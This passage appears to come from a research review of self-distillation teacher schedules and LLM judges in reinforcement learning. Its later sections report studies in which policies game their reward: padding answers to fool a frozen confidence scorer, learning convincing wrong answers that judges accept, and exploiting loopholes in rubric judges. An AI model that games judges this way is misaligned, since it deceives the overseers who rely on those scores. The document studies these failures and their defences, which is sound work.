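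They conclude that *isolation periods*, when the copy doesn't change at all, matter more than the copy's age. Temporary drift in the policy can't affect the copy during these periods. Their main evidence is that the EMA copy with a decay of 0.96 scored 4.2 points lower than the copy on the 50-step schedule and had less stable entropy, even though the two have the same average age.

The table supports this only in part. Scores did not improve steadily as isolation increased from 3 to 20 steps, and the 3-step schedule beat the 20-step one. The frozen copy had the longest isolation, but it scored below both the 50-step schedule and the slower EMA.

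The winning schedule is identical to a frozen teacher until step 50, and a refresh at step 100 comes too late to affect the result. Its lead of 5.8 points over the frozen teacher, about 12 of the 210 test questions, therefore depends on a single refresh in a single run.

### The same schedules over 300 steps

Guo and colleagues then trained for 300 steps, or about two and a half passes through the chemistry questions, and the schedule that had performed best in the sweep performed worst. With a refresh every 50 steps, accuracy peaked at 0.744 on step 187, fell to zero by step 189 and never recovered.

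They also tested biology, physics and tool use, and added a method of their own that refreshes the copy only after measured progress. In this table, each cell gives the peak accuracy followed by the accuracy at step 300:

| Task | Every 50 steps | EMA, decay 0.96 | Refresh after progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.744, 0.000 | 0.798, 0.713 | 0.809, 0.806 |
| Biology | 0.560, 0.000 | 0.569, 0.471 | 0.573, 0.485 |
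| Physics | 0.702, 0.670 | 0.728, 0.660 | 0.735, 0.703 |
| Tool use | 0.612, 0.467 | 0.641, 0.481 | 0.643, 0.536 |

The progress-based method scores highest in every row, but it leads EMA by only 0.2 to 1.1 points at the peak, compared with 1.4 to 9.3 points at the end. Much as with lagged voters, the choice of schedule matters mainly when nobody picks a good checkpoint. The method didn't always prevent a decline. After its peak, it lost almost nine points in biology, nearly as much as EMA, and almost 11 in tool use.

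Runs in chemistry and biology, with three seeds each, gave similar results. The 50-step schedule collapsed in all six runs, between steps 189 and 230 in chemistry and between steps 120 and 170 in biology. In chemistry, the progress-based method ended at 0.805 on average and EMA at 0.711, with standard deviations of about 0.01. In biology, the averages were 0.482 and 0.471, a gap of about half a question on the 50-question test.

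Guo and colleagues blame the collapse on a badly timed refresh. At step 150 of the first chemistry run, the policy's entropy was unusually high, at about 0.98, and the refresh copied this unstable state into the teacher. Later refreshes copied the damage. The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well, because the policy reached its best test accuracy 37 steps after the step-150 refresh.

A control experiment gives better support. The researchers froze the teacher in use at step 100 of the 50-step run and kept it until step 300. With the teacher frozen, the run didn't collapse and ended at 0.765. So the later refreshes probably caused the failure, though this compares only single runs. Unlucky timing seems less likely, since some seeds should then have avoided collapse, and none did. Instead, the problem may build up gradually with each refresh.

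### Refreshing only after progress

The progress-based method, consolidation-gated teacher refresh (CGTR), checks every five steps whether to copy the policy into the teacher. It does so only if all of these conditions hold:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh.
2. The average reward over the last five steps exceeds its level at the last refresh by more than 0.05.
3. The longest response in the last five steps is less than 3.2 times the average length.

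The first chemistry run refreshed the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. At step 130 the average reward was 0.844, so another refresh would have required an average above 0.894. The policy never reached that level, so the teacher stayed frozen for the remaining 170 steps, during which test accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806.

The second condition guarantees that the teacher eventually freezes in every run. The reward can't exceed 1, and each refresh raises the reward needed for the next one by more than 0.05, so there can be at most 19 refreshes however long training lasts. CGTR is in effect a rule for when to freeze the teacher. The rule worked well in this run, where the teacher frozen at step 100 ended at 0.765, compared with 0.725 for one frozen at the start.

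Guo and colleagues also removed the conditions one at a time. Without the reward condition, the run refreshed the copy six times and collapsed at step 218. Without the minimum wait, it refreshed the copy 12 times and accuracy ended at 0.731. Without the length condition, it made one extra refresh and accuracy ended at 0.771. The reward condition clearly matters most, while the effect of the length condition is so small that confirming it would take more than one run.

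The reward in these experiments is correctness, judged against an answer key, which makes CGTR hard to transfer to a policy that rewards itself. In the majority-vote runs of Shafayat and colleagues, the reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. A gate based on that reward would have opened then and copied the shortcut into the teacher. A self-rewarding system would need some questions with known answers to operate the gate safely.

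### Warning signs

The length condition comes from the run that refreshed the copy every two steps. About 12 steps before the average response length jumped, a few responses became much longer than the rest, which raised the ratio of the longest response to the average.

This ratio is easy to compute but has limitations. Early in training, one to three responses out of 64 were enough to push it over the threshold while the average length remained low. It also falls again once the collapse is complete, because with an average of 6,690 tokens and a limit of 8,192, it can't exceed about 1.2. And it isn't designed to detect other failures, such as the collapse of the 50-step schedule, in which the policy produced repetitive text and its entropy fell towards zero.

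Guo and colleagues also track the KL divergence between the policy and its teacher copy. While the copy stays fixed, the policy gradually comes to match it. A useful refresh moves the copy ahead of the policy again, so the divergence jumps and then shrinks as the policy catches up. If the copy was never far behind, a refresh changes little and the divergence doesn't jump. In the runs that went wrong this way, entropy then rose slowly as refreshes transferred the policy's drift to the copy.

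The average divergence is much less informative. It was 0.031 for the failed two-step schedule, 0.085 for the three-step schedule and 0.005 for the 50-step schedule. The 8-step schedule averaged 0.004, almost the same as the 50-step schedule, but its accuracy was 16 points lower.

Entropy can be misleading too. It rose to about 3 in the EMA run, which slowly lost accuracy, and fell towards zero in the run that collapsed. But it also ended low, at 0.165, in the sweep's frozen-teacher run, which was stable.

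### When the frozen teacher did better

Kim, Luo and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026). They used SDPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reasons at length, on the DAPO mathematics problems. With an EMA teacher with a decay of 0.95, the policy's responses shortened faster and its accuracy fell further than with a frozen teacher.

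The frozen teacher was the less harmful of the two, but with a full solution in its prompt, it still reduced the policy's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems by about 40% from an initial 54.7%. GRPO raised accuracy slightly, to 56.0%.

Kim and colleagues trace the damage to how a model writes when it has seen the solution. They gave the model 100 difficult problems and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". Without the solution, its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 doubt words. With the full solution in its prompt, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 doubt words. A model that can see the answer has little need to reconsider. The policy learns to write the same way without seeing the answer, so it becomes less likely to catch its own mistakes.

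To test whether this confident style was harmful in itself, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written with the solution in its prompt. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. It fell only to 51.0% after fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without the solution. Training on correct responses can thus make a model reason worse. The larger drop may be due to the missing doubt, the shorter length or both, since responses in the first set averaged about 2,000 tokens and those in the second about 12,000.

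A further experiment tested the role of doubt more directly by penalising the ten words during GRPO. Accuracy fell again, though less than with SDPO. The penalty also shortened the responses, so the result is only partial evidence that suppressing doubt lowers accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. Policies trained with SDFT sometimes opened an answer with "Based on the text..." even though their prompt included no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss stopped this, but a change that runs through the whole response can't be fixed so easily.

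### Why a moving copy repeats the push

Kim and colleagues describe the moving teacher as a feedback loop. As the policy becomes more confident, so does the copy that follows it, and the copy is more confident still when its prompt contains a solution. A simple model shows how the speed at which the copy follows the policy affects this loop.

Let $\ell_0$ be the log-odds that the starting model writes some token, such as "wait", at a given point. Suppose that a solution in the prompt changes the log-odds by $\delta$, and that the policy always learns to match its teacher fully. With a frozen copy, the policy ends at $\ell_0 + \delta$ and stays there. A refresh moves the copy to $\ell_0 + \delta$, and the solution then shifts its target by another $\delta$. After $n$ refreshes, the policy arrives at

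$$\ell_n = \ell_0 + (n+1)\,\delta$$

An EMA copy does the same thing continuously. If we treat the average as acting on log-odds, a copy with decay $\alpha$ closes a share $1-\alpha$ of the gap at each step, so it moves by $(1-\alpha)\,\delta$. With a decay of 0.95, it moves another $\delta$ every 20 steps.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model writes "wait" with probability 0.2 and the solution cuts the odds to a third. Training with a frozen teacher lowers the policy's probability to 0.077. Refreshing the teacher once lowers it to 0.027, and a second refresh lowers it to 0.009. If a token that begins the right method also starts at 0.2 and the solution triples its odds, a frozen teacher raises its probability to 0.43, one refresh raises it to 0.69, and a second raises it to 0.87.

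A faster copy therefore amplifies whatever the extra information adds, useful or harmful. A frozen copy applies the push once, which limits both the damage and the gain. This would explain why Shenfeld and colleagues found the frozen teacher weaker while Kim and colleagues found it safer. The model leaves out noise. In the model, the solution also has the same effect every time, but in practice the push towards a right method should shrink as the policy learns it.

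Under the model, a less informative hint should also make a moving teacher less dangerous, because $\delta$ is smaller. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solution and kept only the final write-up, the language model's responses still averaged 12,036 tokens and 159.8 doubt words. SDPO with this shorter hint did less damage, though the policy still ended below its starting accuracy.

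Shenfeld and colleagues also used a weaker hint in SDFT when they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, another model that reasons at length, on medical demonstrations that contained no reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, while its average response shrank only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens. The teacher was a moving EMA copy, so a moving teacher doesn't by itself destroy a model's reasoning habits.

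### The choice of test

The studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry set has only six types of question, which are the same in training and testing, and that Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 coding problems. A policy can do well on such tests with a short, confident routine. The DAPO set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the competition problems used for testing are not among them.

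Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 DAPO problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO raised the training score quickly and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. SDPO hurt performance on new competition problems more when the training set was smaller. A model can therefore reach high accuracy on a narrow task while getting worse at others.

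That is a problem for the evidence in favour of moving copies, because Guo and colleagues report only tests that closely resemble the training tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues did check other abilities. After SDFT on chemistry, the average over six general benchmarks fell only from 65.5% to 64.5%, though accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8%. They didn't report the same check for a frozen teacher, so we don't know how much of this loss comes from the copy's movement.

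The confidence loop does not explain every failure of a moving copy. In the chemistry run by Guo and colleagues, the EMA copy's policy became less certain, and its entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0. In the mathematics runs, SDPO lowered the DeepSeek model's entropy from 0.378 to 0.248.

Batch size may be part of the reason. Guo and colleagues used 64 responses per step and Kim and colleagues used 2,048, both with a learning rate of 0.00001. Small batches make each update noisier, and a moving copy absorbs some of that noise, which could spread the probabilities out. With large batches, the consistent push towards confidence would dominate. This is a guess, because no published comparison has varied both batch size and the copy's speed.

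### Scores to maximise and targets to match

With a confidence reward, freezing the copy can cause the same failure that it prevents in self-distillation. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested its confidence-based method, Intuitor, with either the live policy or a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer. After about 100 updates against the frozen scorer, the policy had learned to append an extra problem that it had already solved. The copy assigned high confidence to this easy text, so the reward rose while responses grew longer and accuracy fell. Training with the live scorer stayed stable.

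Self-distillation is different because the copy supplies a target for the policy to match. If the policy becomes more certain of a token than the copy is, training pushes it back.

Suppose instead that the reward is the copy's log-probability, and that the copy gives the token "2" a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative, "1", a probability of 0.2. Then "2" earns −0.22 and "1" earns −1.61. This gap of 1.39 stays the same however certain the policy becomes, so unless a KL penalty stops it, training pushes the probability of "2" to 1. Over whole responses, training pushes the policy toward any text that the copy scores highly, including kinds of text that nobody had in mind when choosing the reward, and a copy that never changes keeps giving that text the same high scores.

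A live confidence scorer makes adding easy text to an answer less rewarding. Easy text raises the average only if the scorer is more confident about it than about the rest of the answer. A frozen scorer's confidence in a given solution never changes, but a live scorer's confidence grows as training sharpens the policy, so adding easy text raises the average less. This makes the live score harder to inflate in this way, but no more accurate.

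Later work suggests that the stability doesn't last. *No Free Lunch* found that confidence and entropy rewards improve base models early in training, sometimes as much as rewards for correct answers do, but then lower accuracy below its starting level. Instruction-tuned models gained little even at first. Confidence rewards also eventually failed in the runs by Rahman and colleagues. Intuitor's comparison is therefore good evidence against a frozen confidence scorer, but weak evidence that a live one is safe. It also tested only these two extremes, so we can't tell from it how a slowly moving confidence scorer would behave.

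### Run length and the starting model

Even within one study, the ranking can change with the length of training. In the chemistry experiments by Guo and colleagues, the EMA teacher led the frozen one by 0.713 to 0.697 after 100 steps. In the 300-step runs, EMA reached a higher peak, 0.798 against 0.738, but the frozen teacher finished ahead, at 0.725 against 0.713. The better choice therefore depends on whether training stops at the peak or runs for the full 300 steps.

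The comparisons that favour EMA tend to measure peak performance. Hübotter and colleagues report the best accuracy in the first 90 steps, alongside the average, and Shenfeld and colleagues generally keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. These are reasonable ways to choose a model, but they can't show whether a schedule is safe to leave running.

The right lag also depends on the starting model. A frozen copy keeps pulling the policy towards its starting behaviour, which helps if that behaviour was good. Kim and colleagues began with a model that already solved 92% of MATH500 and relied on long, self-correcting reasoning, so moving away from that behaviour risked losing much of its ability. On the chemistry task, Qwen3-8B started at about 41% in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at about 32% in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. A teacher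 that stayed close to those models would have preserved many of their mistakes.

The starting model must also be able to use the extra information, or its copy will be a poor teacher however quickly it is updated. On chemistry, SDFT with a 3-billion-parameter model did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, but with 7 and 14 billion parameters it did better by about four and seven points. Similarly, SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

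All four comparisons of self-teacher speed used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the best decay could differ for larger models, which respond more strongly to the extra information. A more useful comparison would set the lag by how far the policy has moved from its copy instead of by a number of steps, and would test the trained models on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

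## Does a fixed or separate LLM judge avoid the problem?

A fixed judge can't drift with the policy, and a judge from another model family doesn't share the policy's weights. But either judge can still miss the policy's mistakes, and training can steer the policy towards wrong answers the judge accepts.

### What a change of judge removes

The main options separate the judge from the policy to different degrees:

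| Judge | Does its standard move during training? | Does it share the policy's weights? | Does it share the policy's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the policy | No | Yes, those from the start | Most of those present at the start |
| Model from another family | No | No | Some |
| Larger model | No | No | Some, usually fewer |
| Judge retrained alongside the policy | Yes | Depends on the starting model | Depends on the data used for retraining |

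Models with separate weights can make similar errors because most language models train on similar web text, and some train on text that other models wrote. If the judge or a close relative of it produced part of the policy's training data, the judge may favour the policy's answers because they resemble its own. Researchers call this *preference leakage*. It resembles the self-preference described earlier, but it can occur between models from different developers.

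Freezing a judge's weights also doesn't keep its error rate constant, because that rate depends on the answers it grades. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of convincing ones. If 80% of the policy's wrong answers are clumsy, the judge accepts half of all wrong answers. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and $\beta = 1$, each round of training multiplies the ratio of convincing to clumsy wrong answers by $e^{0.9-0.4}$, or about 1.65. After six rounds, 83% of the wrong answers are convincing and the judge accepts 82% of all wrong answers.

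### A frozen copy as the judge

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, used a frozen copy of the initial policy to grade answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question comes with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and the copy decides whether the answer meets each one. The method then divides the reward among the answer's tokens according to their influence on the verdict. For question $x$, answer $y$, criterion $c$ and verdict $z$, token $t$ gets a share

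$$\alpha_t \propto \exp(b_t/\tau), \qquad b_t = e_t^\top\, \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y, c)$$

Here $e_t$ is the judge's vector representation of the token, $b_t$ estimates the token's contribution to the verdict, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads the reward. If the judge wrongly accepts an answer, the tokens that led to the error get the most credit, so the policy could also learn the judge's mistakes more quickly from this finer reward.

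Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several judges to see whether a stronger one would help. The model's average score over four test sets rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with the frozen copy as judge. It reached 44.7 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, 45.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 45.3 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The largest judge, 20 times the policy's size, added only 0.7 points over the frozen copy.

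The rubrics probably explain much of this result. Checking whether an answer mentions a drug interaction is easier than knowing that it should mention one, and the rubric supplies that knowledge from outside the model. The scores also come from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, apparently the same one that served as the largest judge. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option test with an answer key, the policy scored only 26.1% after training on science questions with the frozen judge, while guessing gives 25%.

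A frozen copy had mixed results without such rubrics. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on unlabelled examples of social reasoning. In their baseline, a frozen copy judged the policy's answers directly. In their own method, the same copy compared each pair of different answers by writing tests that would favour one over the other. If the answers disagree about whether "nice job" is praise or sarcasm, for example, a test might ask whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The copy checks each test against the example, and the answer with the most net support earns the reward. These are the average scores over three training runs:

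| Test | No training | Direct verdicts | Evidence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA (intentions) | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
| PrefEval (user preferences) | 44.7 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

Direct verdicts helped a little on three benchmarks and hurt on the fourth. Both methods used the same frozen weights, so the difference comes from what the researchers asked the copy to do. In a single-run comparison on PrefEval, accuracy reached 77.8% when the copy wrote new tests for the policy's latest answers, but only 46.6% when the tests stayed the same throughout training. A judge with fixed weights can therefore adapt to the policy if it writes new tests as the policy changes.

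Ong and colleagues also examined cases in which the direct verdict preferred a wrong answer. The evidence tests reversed 50% of these preferences on MOSEI and 43% on UR-FUNNY. Choosing at random would reverse about half, so the test scores are better evidence that the method works than these reversals are.

A frozen copy can also use the input to judge an output. In *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kong, Wang and colleagues had a chemistry model translate a molecule into a description, and rewarded the model according to how likely a frozen copy was to recover the molecule from that description. The original molecule provides a known correct answer, but an inaccurate description could still score well if the copy misread it as describing that molecule. The method replaces the frozen copy with the newer model at the start of each phase, a form of periodic refresh.

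### When acceptance rises and accuracy doesn't

Mathematics allows a more direct check, because a program can compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this for Qwen3 models trained on their own verdicts about GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The training had two rounds, each with four steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
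2. The same model grades them without seeing the correct answer. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counts as acceptance.
3. An accepted answer and a rejected answer to the same question form a pair.
4. DPO on these pairs updates the policy.

A program separately compared the final answers with the correct ones, but its results never entered a prompt or a reward. Zhou's main measure is the *judge–truth gap*, the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

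On 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate for the 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 0.72 to 0.94 during training, averaged over three runs. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between acceptance rate and accuracy grew from 0.51 to 0.74, so roughly two-thirds of the final gap existed before training began.

The policy's answers had changed in a way that made its errors harder to detect. With the judge held at its original weights, the share of wrong answers it accepted on 128 questions rose from 65% to 89%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The accepted wrong answers were clearly structured and shorter on average than before training, but contained arithmetic errors.

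In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, and the gap barely changed. This suggests that the judge's reward caused the inflation. However, even rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. The set-up left little room for any reward to improve the policy, so the flat accuracy under self-judging is weaker evidence than the rise in acceptance.

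### How large can the gap get?

Let $A$ be the policy's accuracy, and suppose that the judge accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong answers with probability $b$. Its overall acceptance rate is $Aa + (1-A)b$. Subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-A)\,b - A\,(1-a) \;\le\; 1-A$$

Wrongly accepted answers increase the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy, and wrongly rejected ones reduce it. In one of Zhou's runs, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of right ones after training. With 20% of answers right, the gap is 0.8 × 0.906 − 0.2 × 0.035, or about 0.72.

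If we use the accuracy at the time of measurement, the bound follows from arithmetic alone, because the judge can't wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. In that case it isn't falsifiable, as Zhou describes it. The average gap reached 0.74 out of a maximum of about 0.80, which is more informative than the bound itself.

Under this bound, if a policy is right 95% of the time, its gap can't exceed 0.05, however lenient the judge is. On tasks where a policy usually fails, it can gain much more reward without improving, and these are often the tasks where people most want training to help.

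### Larger judges and a panel of three

Zhou had other models grade the answers from one run, without training them. The "before" and "after" columns refer to the policy's training, and the panel accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
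| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

Larger judges did somewhat better, but the 14-billion-parameter judge still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. The Llama judge accepted fewer, largely because it was stricter overall. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. It also rejected more than a third of the right answers, so its approval was only slight evidence that an answer was correct.

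A panel works well when its members make unrelated mistakes. If the three judges had accepted wrong answers independently at the rates in the table, they would have unanimously accepted about 47% of them instead of 55%. Their errors overlap because the same features lead each judge to accept an answer.

Suppose two judges each accept 90% of convincing wrong answers and 10% of clumsy ones, and half of the wrong answers are convincing. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers, but 41% are accepted by both, compared with 25% if the judges' errors were independent. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, both judges accept 81%. Zhou proves that no voting rule can avoid this problem if an extra acceptance never counts against an answer and all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility.

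Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Training against only the Llama judge, which is from another model family, left a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on the same 128 questions. Part of this reduction may come from the Llama judge's general strictness.

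### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then tried two ways to make the judge solve the problem itself. In the first, a prompt told the judge to work out the answer before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. In the second, the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accepted only if they matched. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Both figures come from the 128-question subset.

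Zhou attributes this to *anchoring*, in which the displayed answer biases the judge's own solution towards it. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge given the first prompt accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, so it can't have been solving the problems independently.

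This doesn't establish that seeing the policy's answer caused all the judge's errors. In the standard set-up, the judge could write at most 256 tokens and had to give its score before its explanation, which left little room for calculation. In a related experiment, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer and let it reason for up to 2,048 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

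The fix also prevented false rewards during training. The judge wrote its own solution without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy earned its reward by matching that solution. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

Having the judge commit to an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem and doesn't share the policy's mistake. In Zhou's experiment, the judge and policy started from the same weights, but the judge solved 93% of the problems while the policy, which had to answer without normal reasoning, solved about 20%. If a judge and policy both count 1 as a prime, the judge will commit to 11 and then accept the policy's 11, so the shared error still earns a reward.

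The method also needs final answers that a program can match exactly. It is unclear what a judge should commit to before grading an essay, though Zhou suggests it could write its grading criteria first.

### Where the gap was small

The largest gaps depend on an unusual setup in which Zhou deliberately suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, by turning off its thinking mode and asking for a short structured answer. With normal reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter policy started at an accuracy of 0.836 on a related set of problems, and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the policy started at 0.893 and the gap was slightly negative.

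With normal reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the policy's wrong answers after training, so a small gap doesn't mean that the judge catches errors. The gap was small because the policy gave few wrong answers.

The outcome also varied when Zhou ran the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. In the other two, the acceptance rate didn't rise. A single run without the problem therefore doesn't show that the set-up is safe.

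A programming experiment is better evidence that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions. With its normal reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of a set of recent coding problems. Zhou generated 16 programs for each problem and selected one that the same model, acting as judge, accepted. This raised the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the actual pass rate to 0.59, from 0.20 for a single program. The pass rate itself rose only from 27% to 29%. Selecting programs that the judge accepted had much the same effect as training on them.

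The coding results also show that the fix depends heavily on the judge's ability. Making the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

### How fixed judges fail over longer training

Zhou's training lasted only a few rounds. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed policies for 600 steps of GRPO on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the fixed judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each policy's answers to questions from a different test set. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for these checks.

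Both judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy rose at first on the medical test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

A constant bias in either judge couldn't cause this divergence, because it would shift a whole curve without changing its shape. The stronger judge could still have given lower scores to a new style that was no worse, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison alone can't rule this out. They also found that the policy's later answers were less varied and closer to a template. This fits their explanation that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many questions, so a single shortcut can earn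 reward on all of them.

Their remedy randomly drops part of each rubric at every step and scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But it changed the peak scores much less, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Random omission therefore slows the exploitation of a fixed judge, but stopping training at the peak would achieve most of the same benefit if someone can identify the peak.

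The policy won't necessarily find every flaw in a fixed judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that compare answers with a reference answer but sometimes accept meaningless text. It predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first from the flaw's *exposure*, the rate at which the policy produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step, compared with only about 0.2 for a pattern that appears in 0.1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time.

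In all 12 of the main runs in which the policy exploited a flaw, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have identified that flaw in only six of them. The policy exploited flaws only on hard questions, partly because GRPO gives a success more weight when successes are rare. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.6, but if six do, each has an advantage of only about 0.6.

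In these experiments, Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns, and runs without this step showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The results are therefore better evidence of which flaw comes first than of how often exploitation happens in practice. They also show that a bigger judge isn't always safer, since one of the hardest to fool had only half a billion parameters.

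Using a copy of the policy as the judge may have another disadvantage, related to exposure. Lyu and colleagues note that the two factors can rise together when a judge accepts a format the policy favours. This seems especially likely when the judge and policy have the same weights, although none of their judges was a copy of the policy.

### Retraining the judge with the policy

A fixed judge can also stop being useful even if the policy never exploits its errors. As the policy improves, all its answers may meet the general criteria and get the same score, which makes every GRPO advantage zero and leaves no signal to train on. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses this by retraining the generator, the model that writes the criteria. The generator reads a question and the policy's current answers, then writes weighted yes-or-no criteria meant to distinguish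 those answers. A frozen verifier applies the criteria to each answer.

The generator earns part of its reward for criteria that divide the answers. If a share $v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is proportional to $v(1-v)$, which is highest when half of them do. But swapping every "yes" and "no" would leave this reward unchanged, so a generator whose criteria favored the worst answers could score just as well. The other part of the reward therefore tests whether the criteria correctly order a separate list of answers whose ranking is already known, which gives the judge a standard that doesn't come from its own scores.

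An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained with rubrics from the retrained generator won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 38.5% before training. With fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model, it won 58.5%. The retrained generator also produced scores 2.7 to 5.5 points higher on three other benchmarks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the larger model wrote its rubrics without seeing the policy's answers. In a second round of training, which is a closer test, the policy improved more on all four benchmarks with a generator updated on its latest answers than with the previous version of the generator.

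The same experiments show that a judge's accuracy on standard tests does not reliably predict how useful it is for training. On JudgeBench, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which outputs a score without a written verdict, picked the better answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the retrained system. Yet the policy trained on the reward model's scores won only 35.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, less than before training.

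Language models graded these comparisons too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the main scores, and GPT-4.1, the second grader, also found consistent gains. The trained policies also improved on mathematics, science and coding tests, which don't depend on an LLM's opinion. A live experiment in WeChat's search service found increases in searches, time spent and positive user behaviour. However, it compared the new model with the previous production model, and people may use a service more without getting more accurate answers.

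Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tested a retrained judge against a frozen one more directly. Their system has a challenger that writes difficult tasks, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. To avoid training the judge on its own scores, they create pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was made:

- **Different roles:** The solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer questions.
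- **Smaller steps:** An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for up to ten iterations and reported each version's best checkpoint, which they chose using the benchmark scores:

| Version | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
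| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Retrained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen judge produced about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tests and three-fifths on open-ended ones. The two versions performed similarly for three iterations, then the frozen one levelled off. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the solver reaching the limit of what the fixed judge could distinguish. Part of the other version's advantage appears on tests with answer keys, so an LLM grader's preferences can't explain all of it.

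The system is only partly independent of outside supervision. Its judge started as an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had already learned to rank answers, while the challenger and solver both started from the same base model.

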